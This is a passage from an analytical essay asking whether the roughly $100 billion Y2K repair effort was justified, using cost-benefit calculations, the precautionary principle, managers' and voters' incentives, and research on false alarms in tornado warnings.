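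But some firms certainly did have failures, including more than 15 percent of small French businesses, and the French economy did not suffer noticeably. This supports Quiggin more than an absence of failures would, because it shows that firms recovered from the fault itself. Guenier found it hard to believe that every large organisation had finished on time and missed nothing. Since there were still few major problems, he conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much.

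Whether fix on failure is cheaper depends on how common the fault is and how much a failure costs. Kraft had to test 832 factory controllers to find about three faulty ones:

832 ÷ 3 = about 277 tests for each fault

If each test cost $200, finding a fault cost about $55,000, so testing was worthwhile only if a failure would have cost more. A stopped production line could easily have cost Kraft more, but a school with a wrongly dated heating report would have lost almost nothing.

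Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of its computerised systems would have stopped without repairs, according to Koskinen. At that rate, it took fewer than two tests on average to find each fault. Waiting to fix systems until they failed would have been a poor choice, because the county could not have paid its staff or many of the residents on benefits.

The calculation assumes that a repair costs the same before and after a failure. One of the programmers who replied to Quiggin in 2006 guessed that it cost about ten times as much afterwards. He also pointed out that if many systems had failed at once, companies would have had to bid against one another for the same few programmers. Fix on failure worked for small firms partly because large companies had finished their repairs and did not need those programmers in January.

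In the comments on his later post, Quiggin agreed that the work had been a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, but he objected that applying an approach suited to a bank more widely had wasted a lot of other people's time and money. He had been on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, where the recommended checks extended to the microwave ovens, and he had persuaded it to put some of the effort into general risk management instead. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the $100 billion went on critical systems and how much on low-risk equipment, so the amount wasted is unknown.

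### What the comparison can show

Italy is a poor example of what happens to a country that does nothing, because its utilities received help from multinationals, its companies used corrected software from abroad, and many of its organisations probably made repairs that nobody counted.

Even the belief that Italy was unready was based on weak information. The Senate Special Committee complained in early 1999 that acceptable assessments from foreign countries were very difficult to get, yet it named Italy, Russia and China among its main worries that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. People closer to the systems were often better informed. For example, some outsiders worried about Russia's natural gas exports, but Finland's gas company, which depended on them completely, correctly said they were safe.

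The record of failures is no more reliable than the record of spending. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to mention their problems. Minor failures may therefore have been more common in the less prepared countries without anybody noticing, although a collapse of the power supply or the banks would have been noticed.

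The comparison shows that the worst forecasts for the late countries were wrong, and that a short, selective repair effort could be enough for an industrial country that had tools and test results from elsewhere. It also supports the charge that small organisations prepared too much, and that too much work went into equipment that would do little harm if it failed. Hardly any large banks or government payment systems waited for their programs to break, so the comparison does not show that they could have.

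Better data could have settled more of this. Researchers would have needed a random sample of organisations in several countries, with a list of each one's systems before the date change showing which it had repaired, set to an earlier date or left alone. They would then have had to record every failure and its cost for at least a year, instead of relying on organisations to report their own. Kajko-Mattsson, Björkman and colleagues (2000), in *Prevention is better than cure*, did something similar on a small scale, checking selected Swedish companies just before and just after the new year. But Sweden was at the top of the spending index, and a check made so early would have missed slow errors like the one at the Sheffield hospital.

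A government department with 1,000 minor systems could have run a cheaper test by leaving 100 of them, chosen at random, unrepaired and counting what went wrong. For important systems, it could have set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and recorded whether the copy failed and how long staff took to get it working again. Many organisations checked whether such copies failed in 1998 and 1999, but they had little reason to time the recovery because they were going to repair the system anyway.

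## How can a precaution be judged if the harm never came?

A perfect count of the unrepaired systems that failed would help show whether Y2K repairs prevented anything. But whether managers in 1998 were right to pay for those repairs depends on what they could have known at the time.

A family that insures its house and never has a fire still made a sensible purchase. A company that spends $1 million repairing a program whose failure would have cost $10,000 prevents a real failure but wastes $990,000.

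### What defenders and critics are arguing about

In an article that Gulf Times published, Thomas wrote that the repairs had prevented tens of thousands of failures. This is a claim about results. If the number was 50,000 and the world spent $200 billion, as Koskinen estimated, each prevented failure cost:

$200 billion ÷ 50,000 = $4 million

A shop with a broken till loses far less than that, so the spending could have been excessive even if Thomas is right about the failures. It could also have been a bargain if even a few of those failures would have shut down a power grid or a large bank.

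De Jager, who wrote the 1993 warning, defends the decision. In the Irish Times' *Y2K: crisis averted or con?*, he says organisations paid because they had tested their systems with "00" dates and the systems had stopped working. That is a good reason to repair a system that failed its test, but not to replace equipment that passed. CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* quotes a practitioner who thought that about 70 percent of the concern had proved unfounded, an estimate many critics would agree with. The practitioner still thought companies had to do the research, because banks and hospitals could not take the chance.

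Quiggin criticises both the results and the decision. He writes that most of the money was unproductive "in retrospect", a judgment based on results that no manager could see in 1998. His criticism of the decision is that the evidence of early 1999 should have changed the policy.

The quiet New Year's Day tells us little about either question, and a small calculation shows why. Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that the unrepaired bug was a grave danger or a slight one. If the danger was grave but the repairs were good, the chance of a quiet day might be 90 percent. If it was slight, the chance might be 99 percent. After a quiet day, the probability that the danger was grave is:

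0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48 percent

The observer started at 50 percent and has learned almost nothing. A quiet day in a country that repaired nothing would be much more informative. If the chance of that was only 10 percent under a grave danger, the probability falls to:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99) = 9 percent

This is why the two sides argue so much about what Italy really did.

### Weighing the cost against the loss

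To judge the decision, one can compare the cost of a repair with the loss it is expected to avoid. Repairing in advance is worthwhile if:

cost of repair < chance of failure × loss if it fails

For example, if a system has a 5 percent chance of failing and a failure would cost $300,000, including repairs, the expected loss is $15,000. Spending $10,000 to fix the system beforehand is therefore worthwhile.

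Repairs rarely remove the whole risk. According to PMI's *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages*, tests of date and number fields were seldom more than 95 percent effective. The benefit of a repair should therefore be calculated from how much it reduces the chance of failure. If the repair lowers that chance from 5 percent to 1 percent, the benefit is 4 percent of $300,000, or $12,000, which still exceeds the cost.

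The same rule gives a break-even point for the whole American effort, which cost about $100 billion. If the feared loss was $1 trillion, the repairs had to reduce its probability by:

$100 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 10 percentage points

Spending $100 billion to prevent a $10 trillion loss, about a year's output of the American economy, was justified if it reduced the probability of that loss by at least 1 percentage point. For a $1 trillion loss, about five weeks' output, the reduction had to be at least 10 percentage points. Nobody knew the real probabilities, but anyone who defends the full $100 billion has to believe that it reduced the risk by enough to meet the threshold for the loss they assume.

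Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was one of the few people to publish numerical odds. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), he says he told the university's departments in July 1998 that there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours. He gave a 15 percent chance of lesser but significant disruption, such as local utility failures, and a 60 percent chance of indirect trouble from business failures abroad. That left a 20 percent chance of no measurable damage. He stressed that the 5 percent was only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

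An American official could have used that 5 percent to decide whether the country should carry on. On IDC's figures, about $50 billion of the spending was still to come in July 1998. Only this money matters for the decision, because nobody could recover what organisations had already spent. If the remaining work would have removed the whole 5 percent risk, it was worthwhile for any loss above:

$50 billion ÷ 0.05 = $1 trillion

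At a 1 percent risk, the potential loss would have had to be $5 trillion to justify the spending. Anderson was writing about Britain and presumably expected repairs to continue, so the risk without them was higher than his figure. A reasonable person in mid-1998 could have supported the spending without believing that civilisation was about to collapse.

People also often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, but most people prefer the certain loss. A government that shares this preference may pay somewhat more than the simple rule allows.

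A programme can break even overall and still waste most of its money. Suppose the feared loss is $1 trillion, the first $30 billion of repairs reduces its chance by 9 percentage points, and the other $70 billion reduces it by 1 point. The first $30 billion avoids an expected loss of $90 billion, while the other $70 billion avoids only $10 billion. The total benefit equals the total cost, but the country would have been $60 billion better off if it had stopped after the first $30 billion.

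### How simultaneous failures change the calculation

The queue for repairs affects how much prevention is worth. If 50 systems fail together and repair crews can fix ten a day, ten are back after one day, ten after two, and the last ten after five. The average outage is:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 days

If the same failures are spread out so that no more than ten happen on any day, each takes one day to clear. The average loss is therefore three times as high when the failures happen together, which justifies spending up to three times as much to prevent each one.

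Some of that loss falls on other people. With 50 failures, the total outage is 150 days. If one owner repairs a system in advance, the other 49 failures cause a total outage of 145 days. The repair saves five days, but the owner's own system would have been out for only three on average. People further back in the queue gain the other two days, which the owner has no financial reason to count.

Brown and Campbell used a more general version of this argument to justify the government's involvement. A firm could choose a Y2K strategy that was rational for itself but harmful to others. They thought public scrutiny had led firms to invest more in repairs.

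Owners also don't need to repair every system early to avoid a long queue. If they repair 40 of the 50 in advance and those repairs work, crews can clear the other ten in a day. A policy of fix on failure would then cause little disruption for those ten.

### When is it better to wait?

Instead of repairing now or after a failure, an owner can wait and repair later, but still before the deadline. This saves money if repairs get cheaper, as they did for Y2K, or if somebody else's tests show that the system is sound.

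Take a firm that can check and repair its factory controllers now for $1 million. In a year, the price will be $400,000, and the manufacturer will have announced whether this model has the fault. The firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it does. If so, there is a 10 percent chance that the late repair will miss the deadline and the factory will stop. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.5 × ($400,000 + 0.1 × loss from a stoppage)

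If a stoppage would cost $5 million, waiting costs $450,000 on average, and the firm should wait. If it would cost $20 million, waiting costs $1.2 million on average, and the firm should repair now. The two choices cost the same on average if a stoppage would cost $16 million.

Nobody could be sure of the lower price, and in 1996 people expected a higher one. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) drew on surveys of people who had done the work and found that even companies that started late usually met the deadline, but managers had to decide without knowing that.

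Waiting is a poor policy when it makes the eventual repair harder. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was about to install new accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the bank would be able to use the finished system for at most four years before it had to start removing it. The bank went ahead, and its staff made thousands of small modifications. When the supplier produced a corrected version, the bank couldn't install it until programmers had removed most of those modifications, which was very expensive. Choosing different software in 1986 would probably have been much cheaper.

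Economists have studied the same problem for dangers such as greenhouse gases, where the harm depends on how much has built up. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) describes a choice between "learn then act" and "act then learn". Waiting for better science lets society match its efforts to the real danger, but it also leaves a larger risk in the meantime, and cautious people will want to reduce their exposure in advance.

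Their result depends on two features of people's preferences. *Risk aversion* is how much people dislike a gamble, and *prudence* is how strongly they respond to a more uncertain future by saving more now. In their model, the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a standard type of preference with a constant γ (gamma), at a level of consumption *x*, risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition is therefore:

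γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

Economists often use values of 1 or more, and at those values the prospect of learning more about a danger is not a reason to act sooner. The danger may still justify prevention, whether or not anybody expects to learn more about it.

Y2K fits this model only partly. The number of faulty programs grew whenever somebody wrote another one with two-digit years, so it made sense to stop writing them early. But the existing programs did not become more dangerous while their owners waited for better tools, except that the deadline got closer.

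Sunstein's later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), suggests a compromise for irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood. Regulators should buy an "option", paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For Y2K, a company could have completed its inventory and reserved programmers in 1997, then waited for cheaper tools and still had time to finish.

### Repairing critical systems first

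The best policy is therefore a mixed one. Owners should repair a system early if its failure would be very costly or the work would take years, and leave it alone if the expected loss is less than the cost of checking. The invented figures below show how the choice can vary within one country:

| System | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Cost of checking and repair | Better policy |
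|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's account system | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | $10 million | Repair early |
| Controller on a food production line | 0.4% | $500,000 | $2,000 | $200 | Check before the deadline |
| Heating report at a school | 5% | $500 | $25 | $200 | Fix on failure |

The heating report is more than ten times as likely to fail as the controller, but it is still not worth checking. Quiggin recommended much the same policy.

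Anderson's survey of Cambridge University is good evidence for leaving many systems alone, and he published it on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew what would happen. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and housed students. Most of their systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed their date changed by hand in January. Others would fail in ways that did not matter. For example, a heart monitor would print the wrong date on its tape, but doctors read the tape immediately. Suppliers had already provided patches for the major equipment that was affected.

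The university replaced a few systems that nobody could patch, including laboratory counters, burglar alarms and electronic door controls. Anderson found that even these would not have caused a catastrophe if they had failed. If a door control failed, for instance, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that the average small business owner who ignored the bug was acting rationally. He still worried that a large bank might fail because its systems were too complicated to repair quickly.

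The university could wait partly because its suppliers had made repairs, so the survey does not show that those repairs were unnecessary. Finding out which systems were safe to ignore also took months. A mixed policy saves on repairs and detailed tests, but it still requires an inventory of systems.

Fix on failure can also miss a small program with serious consequences, because it works only if people notice the failure. The Down's syndrome program at the Sheffield hospital was local software that kept producing plausible results after it had gone wrong. To catch the error, staff would have needed to check some results by hand in January, even if the program had been low on the hospital's list of critical systems.

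### The precautionary principle

These calculations require a probability, and there may be no good estimate of it for a new danger. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting without waiting for certainty. Sunstein distinguishes weak versions from strong ones.

Weak versions of the precautionary principle hold that a lack of decisive evidence does not by itself justify doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible damage, for which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". Sunstein considers this sensible and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, better evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation.

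Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the people who create the risk. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, says the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear this burden. The legal scholar Richard Stewart describes a version that would prohibit a potentially harmful activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. A milder version would require supporters to use the best available technology.

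Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, called the Y2K work an important but unexpected example of the precautionary principle. It was unexpected because the governments and corporations that championed the work routinely opposed precautionary policies on environmental dangers such as global warming. Phillimore and Davison also noted that there was little discussion afterwards of whether the expense had been justified. The most common answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side".

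Y2K fits the weak version of the precautionary principle, though embedded chips fit it better than payroll programs do. There was little scientific uncertainty about a payroll program, because a programmer could set its clock forward and watch it fail, but estimates of the number of faulty chips varied widely. In either case, the weak version does not determine how much to spend. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, so decision-makers still have to weigh costs and benefits.

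"Just to be on the safe side" can justify almost any expense if nobody asks how likely the danger is. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticises the responses to terrorism and the millennium bug for this reason, arguing that people have moved from asking what is probable to asking what is possible. Quiggin similarly wrote that the precautionary principle should not justify a comprehensive attempt to reduce risk to zero.

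Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that it gives no guidance. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against every possible harm would forbid both an activity and a ban on it. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. If it requires longer tests for new medicines, it protects people from unsafe drugs, but some patients will die while they wait for a good one.

Some Y2K precautions caused harm or risked causing it. A repair caused the American spy satellite failure. Anderson described a British medical practice that began giving most of its highly dependent patients 90 days of medicine instead of 30. Britain had 370,000 insulin-dependent patients, and if every practice had done the same, supplies would quickly have run out. He also feared that officials might activate an old emergency scheme for cutting off ordinary telephone lines. That could have caused panic,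 left frail people unable to call for help, and disrupted the electricity companies, which depended on telecommunications.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replied that Sunstein had attacked an exaggerated version of the principle. He treats the strong principle as a presumption that a company can overcome with evidence. An American drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and this requirement has not paralysed medicine. Regulators can also require a warning or a partial restriction instead of a ban. Sachs accepted that lawmakers should consider the risks of a precaution, but did not think a speculative side effect should count as much as a well-documented danger.

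Sachs also argued that too much analysis can cause paralysis. The American law on toxic chemicals required the Environmental Protection Agency to compare the costs and benefits of several alternatives before restricting a chemical, which left the agency unable to remove known hazards from the market. The European Environment Agency collected other cases in which people ignored early and even "loud and late" warnings. Sunstein acknowledged that governments had responded too slowly to some real risks, including asbestos.

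Sachs's version is easier to defend because it allows trade-offs, but that makes it mainly a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Such a rule would have been useful for Y2K, because Anderson found that suppliers' replies to their customers gave no reliable assurance. Hospitals across Britain wrote to the same manufacturers and got the same evasive answers. The government's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a clearing house because it could not verify the information. A drug company's evidence is more useful because a regulator examines it.

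### Collecting evidence while the work goes on

A programme is much easier to evaluate if its managers plan for evaluation from the start. The cheapest method is to log every system they test, including those that pass. For each fault, the log should record what would have happened without a repair, how long a workaround would have taken, and what it cost to find and fix the fault. Anderson did some of this in his survey, but he complained that many organisations had spent a fortune and refused to share their findings.

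People who fill in a log can exaggerate the danger if they want new equipment. Some Cambridge departments asked to replace computers when other departments planned to reset the date on the same models and keep them, and one wanted a new microwave oven for its staff room. Someone from outside the department should therefore check a sample of the entries.

Two separate test teams can also estimate how many faults both have missed. If one team finds 40 faults in a program, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

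40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the teams have found 46 different faults, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the faults are equally easy to find. Some faults are usually harder to find, so more than four probably remain.

Logs show which faults existed, but people still have to guess how much harm those faults would have caused. An untreated comparison group reduces the guesswork. Anderson noticed a natural one in 1998, when his local water company was spending about £30 million on the Y2K bug and a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1 percent of that. He doubted that their systems differed enough to explain the gap. If a regulator had recorded every fault at both companies through 2000, it would have had some evidence of what the extra spending achieved.

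A random sample is better, because the companies that spend little may differ in other ways. Suppose an agency sets the clocks forward on 100 randomly chosen, unrepaired minor systems and none fails. The true failure rate may still not be zero. With a rate of 3 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8 percent

After 100 successes, the agency can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 percent. If a failure costs $5,000, the expected loss is less than $150 per system, so it is not worth paying $200 to check each of the others. For a system whose failure could kill people, 100 successes would be far too few.

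Managers should decide when to stop checking by following a rule they wrote down before they saw the results. Otherwise they can explain away any good news. Forecasters had predicted widespread computer failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999. Both dates passed quietly, and Quiggin complained that this did not affect judgements about 2000. The forecasts were speculative, so the quiet dates were not strong evidence that 2000 would be safe. But anyone who would have worried more if systems had failed on those dates should have worried at least slightly less when they did not.

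A better test would have been the performance of organisations whose systems had to handle 2000 early. Suppose an official begins with a 5 percent belief that the danger is grave, and thinks that a grave danger would have an 80 percent chance of causing a critical failure by July 1999. If there is none, and a slight danger would never cause one, the new probability is:

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) = 1 percent

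The official could have announced in January that such a result would end the checks on low-risk equipment. The rule should also provide more money for repairs if critical systems fail, and take into account any repairs that those organisations had already made.

Finally, somebody independent should review both the evidence and the decisions. One of the European Environment Agency's lessons is that regulators should stay independent of interested parties while still listening to them. Quiggin wanted an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" whom the Catholic Church once appointed to argue against each proposed saint. He doubted this would have prevented excessive Y2K spending, but thought it might have reduced the total.

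The reviewers need access to the test logs and should not work for companies that sell repairs. Their first report should come out while managers can still change the programme. A second should follow at least a year after the deadline, so that it can include errors found late.

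## Why do institutions over-prepare or under-prepare?

The US government spent $8.34 billion on its own Y2K work. That would have covered more than 40 years of its spending on natural disaster preparedness, which was about $195 million a year between 1985 and 2004. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the source of the disaster figure, found that the government should have been spending much more. The same institutions can therefore prepare too much for one danger and too little for another, depending on who pays for a precaution and who gets blamed if something fails.

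### The manager's choice

Quiggin attributes the Y2K spending to the incentives of individual managers. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed could expect modest credit for saving money. But if a system then broke down, colleagues might blame that manager even if the bug had not caused the failure. A manager who recommended repairing everything risked almost nothing, because if no failures followed, everyone could credit the programme.

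Suppose a company can spend $1 million checking its minor systems. Without the checks, there is a 1 percent chance of a failure that would cost $20 million, an expected loss of $200,000, so the company should not pay for them. But the manager who decides would get a $5,000 bonus for saving the money, and would lose a job worth $600,000 if the failure happened. The manager's expected gain from skipping the checks is:

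0.99 × $5,000 − 0.01 × $600,000 = −$1,050

The manager therefore spends $1 million of the company's money to avoid an expected personal loss of about $1,000.

Quiggin adds that everybody benefits when someone shows that a danger is overstated, but the sceptic bears most of the consequences of being wrong. As a result, too few people volunteer to challenge warnings. The National Academies quote an official at a US Air Force communications agency as saying that "every effort under Y2K was done to lower risk" and that this drove all the agency's decisions. An organisation with no other aim has no reason to stop spending while any risk remains.

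According to Quiggin, lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Liability can make a company count harm to others that it might otherwise ignore, but it leads to waste when juries punish sensible decisions because they turned out badly. Quiggin writes that American jurors had been very unsympathetic to organisations that knowingly disregarded a small risk. The Y2K bug was easy for jurors to understand, and outside embedded systems it could be completely repaired, though at high cost. He thought that anyone who sued a company that had skipped full repairs and then had a breakdown was virtually certain to win. Too few serious failures occurred to test this prediction.

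He also used lawsuits to explain why English-speaking countries, which share a legal tradition, worried most about the bug. News also travelled quickly between them, and Australian newspapers reprinted American warnings within days. But lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because Sweden, which has a different legal tradition, ranked first on the Y2K Spending Index.

Blame was not quite as one-sided as Quiggin suggests. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, complains that critics had put computer staff in a "damned-if-you-do and damned-if-you-don't" position by calling the repairs a waste. Still, a few critical articles damage a career less than a lawsuit does, and Quiggin points out that nobody sued over excessive spending. The directors of the Australian utility that could not issue accurate bills did lose their posts, Thomas reports, but after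 a badly managed replacement project, not for being too careful.

### Suppliers, consultants and experts

Some of the people who advised on the bug also sold fixes for it, like the suppliers who used the auditors' demand for certificates to force customers into unnecessary upgrades. A customer might know that an upgrade was unnecessary but still find buying it easier than arguing with the auditors.

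Consultants had a similar reason to recommend replacing software rather than repairing it, because replacement was more profitable. Thomas writes that most companies then added new features, which delayed the work. Some ran out of time to test and had failures later. His account is more credible because he ran Deloitte's Y2K services and had little reason to exaggerate his own industry's faults. The business was so large that Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to house its consultants for General Motors' European work alone.

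Economists who study lobbying expect a small group that gains a lot from a policy to organise to promote it, while the many people who each pay a little have no strong reason to resist. Quiggin thinks this explains only part of the Y2K response. A substantial industry did benefit by the late 1990s, but in his view it amplified an existing concern and did not lobby extensively or trade political favours. The Social Security Administration began its repairs in the late 1980s, before there was much of a Y2K industry, which supports his view.

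In his 2006 blog post, John Q blamed the sellers more, writing that "consultants with an axe to grind" had mostly taken the lead. The two accounts are compatible if consultants mainly influenced their own customers and official committees rather than legislators. John Q also knew of no proper peer-reviewed assessment of the danger in the computing literature, so there was little independent evidence for checking the consultants' advice.

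Honest experts could exaggerate too. The *Communications of the ACM* column points out that companies usually call in well-known consultants only when a project is in trouble. After a few years, a consultant may think that most projects are failing and that ordinary programmers can't be trusted to finish the repairs. The columnist thought the programmers had done the job well and guessed that 99 percent of the repair money was well spent. But he counted almost any repair to a program still in use as worthwhile, regardless of how much harm the program's failure would have done.

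### Did frightened voters force governments to act?

Sociologists use the term *moral panic* for an episode in which the media and politicians suddenly treat some group or condition as a serious threat to society. Quiggin found that Y2K partly fit this description. A problem that specialists had considered fairly minor became a major public concern, and sceptics got much less coverage than doomsayers and officials did. But moral panics usually have a villain, and few people blamed the programmers. Quiggin also noticed that the doomsayers helped the officials, who could present full repair as the sensible middle course between expecting the end of the world and waiting for systems to fail.

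Most of the public did not panic. *Rejection of crisis information*, a survey in a southern American state two months before the date change, found people relatively apathetic after more than a year of heavy coverage, because they saw no personal risk. Gallup found that the share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned about the bug fell from 56 percent in December 1998 to 29 percent a year later. Yet the share who had heard "a great deal" about it rose from 39 percent in December 1998 to 64 percent in August 1999.

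Nor were people most worried in the countries that had prepared most. In December 1999 the polling firm Ipsos (1999) published these answers, which leave out people with no opinion:

| Country | Expected serious, widespread disruption | Expected some economic damage | Expected little or no economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 35% | 63% |
| Britain | 4% | 33% | 62% |
| Italy | 10% | 32% | 58% |
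| Japan | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| South Korea | 12% | 64% | 24% |

Americans and Britons may have been calm because they had heard that the repairs were going well. The poll came too late to show whether public concern had pushed their governments into action in 1998.

Quigley (2008), in *Responding to Crises in the Modern Infrastructure*, compared the American and British operations to test how far market pressures, public opinion and organised interests explained them. If public opinion was decisive, officials should have done roughly what the public wanted, whereas policy shaped mainly by organised interests should have followed the groups with the most at stake. In a separate chapter on aviation, Quigley attributed the regulators' reaction to an industry that already cared greatly about safety, a bug that was hard to understand, and complex technology. These conditions gave regulators reason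 to be thorough even if passengers weren't worried.

British press coverage also fits poorly with the idea that frightened voters drove policy. After Tony Blair gave a speech on the bug, the tabloids either ignored it or gave it a small paragraph, according to the technology journalist Joanne Wallen. She thought this suited the government, which wanted thousands of businesses to act immediately but did not want to alarm everybody else. Robin Guenier of Taskforce 2000 accused the government of deliberately misleading the public, possibly to avoid panic. According to Andy Lawrence, Guenier said the government's own unpublished research showed that a fifth of the country's top 500 companies had not completed a basic inventory. Guenier's job was to raise the alarm, so he had reasons to stress the bad news.

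Press coverage probably had more effect on executives and regulators than on voters. For *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, Harihareswara (2019) looked for research on a programmer's claim that only mass panic had made senior managers act. In the studies she found, the pressure on managers seemed to come from a mixture of press attention, regulators, industry groups and auditors, whose work insurers often required. People inside a company also had to be convinced that the computer department was not just trying to increase its own importance. She spent only a few hours on the question, but her answer is consistent with the polls.

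### Why prevention wins few votes

Voters give politicians little credit for preventing an ordinary disaster. Healy and Malhotra studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using county records of votes, storm and earthquake damage, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They counted spending such as payments to farmers for lost crops as relief, and spending such as flood defences as preparedness. They compared each county with itself across elections, allowing for national trends, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

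When the government raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

To estimate what preparedness was worth, they compared spending in the previous two election cycles with damage in the current one. Spending 1 percent more on preparedness, or $6.7 million, reduced damage by about 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million:

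$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = about $7.40 saved per dollar

This estimate covers a single four-year cycle. Including later years, with allowances for interest and for defences wearing out, raises the paper's estimate to about $15 saved per dollar spent. The margin of error on the 0.105 percent figure implies a saving of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in the first cycle, so even the low end exceeds the amount spent. These figures are averages, and the next project might save less if the government had already built the best ones.

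Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore such a good investment. One was that a project often finishes after the president who started it has left office. But voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one term, or especially large projects, which should be easier to notice.

Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris. Most preparedness spending also pays for shared goods. The government made so few preparedness payments to individuals that the study could not test whether voters would reward them. Nor could it test the effect of news coverage, which tends to follow dramatic rescues. Families also know exactly how much the government helped when they receive a relief cheque, but to judge the benefit of a flood wall they would have to imagine the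 flood without it.

Relief has won votes elsewhere too. When the Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government sent more than 45,000 soldiers and large amounts of aid, and the main governing party gained about 7 percentage points in the affected areas in that year's election. Prevention may also help, but indirectly. *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (Healy and Malhotra, 2010) found that voters punish the president's party for tornado damage. A government that reduced such damage might therefore keep some votes, but the party that benefited might not be the one that paid for the prevention.

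IRGC's *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012) describes how organisations that run infrastructure cut inspections and maintenance simply because the system has not failed. The savings appear in the accounts, but nobody measures the lost safety. Divided ownership makes this worse. According to *Sharing the Watch*, a study of how governments and firms protect infrastructure together, each side may leave the work to the other, because the government assumes that firms already have enough reason to protect valuable assets.

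Y2K avoided most of these problems because it had a date. Suppose a town has a 1 percent chance of a severe flood each year. The chance that it will happen during an official's four-year term is:

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 percent

An official who neglects flood defences will probably leave the job before anyone notices. Most managers preparing for Y2K in 1998 could expect to be in the same job on 1 January 2000, when any failures would show, and their auditors had warned them in writing. The extra care this encouraged did not last. The National Academies found that the Air Force afterwards made little formal effort to use its Y2K work to improve computer security.

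### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore other expert warnings, such as those about climate change. Researchers can more easily study whether false alarms change what people do by looking at tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and about three-quarters of them are false.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A typical difference in that share (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. This suggests that people had learned to ignore warnings, although the study measured casualties rather than behaviour.

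Surveys have given mixed results. Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents protected themselves. Respondents also did not know how often local warnings were false. The casualty figures deserve more weight than the surveys, because people may misremember or overstate how well they responded. Even so, the effect is far from certain.

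These findings apply only partly to a warning like Y2K. A tornado warning does not change the tornado's path, so everybody can see whether the warning was false, but the Y2K warnings led to repairs, so nobody could judge them by the quiet New Year alone. People in tornado country also hear many warnings from the same weather service and can judge its record, while warnings of technology-wide failure are rare and come from different experts.

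Spending a few minutes in a cellar is worthwhile even if three warnings in four are false, but a government could not repeat a $100 billion programme for every alarm. It therefore has more reason than a household to remember past errors, though it should remember them accurately. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many embedded chips would fail, which is a good reason to question a similar forecast from the same people, but they were right that unrepaired payroll programs would get dates wrong.

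### Changing the incentives

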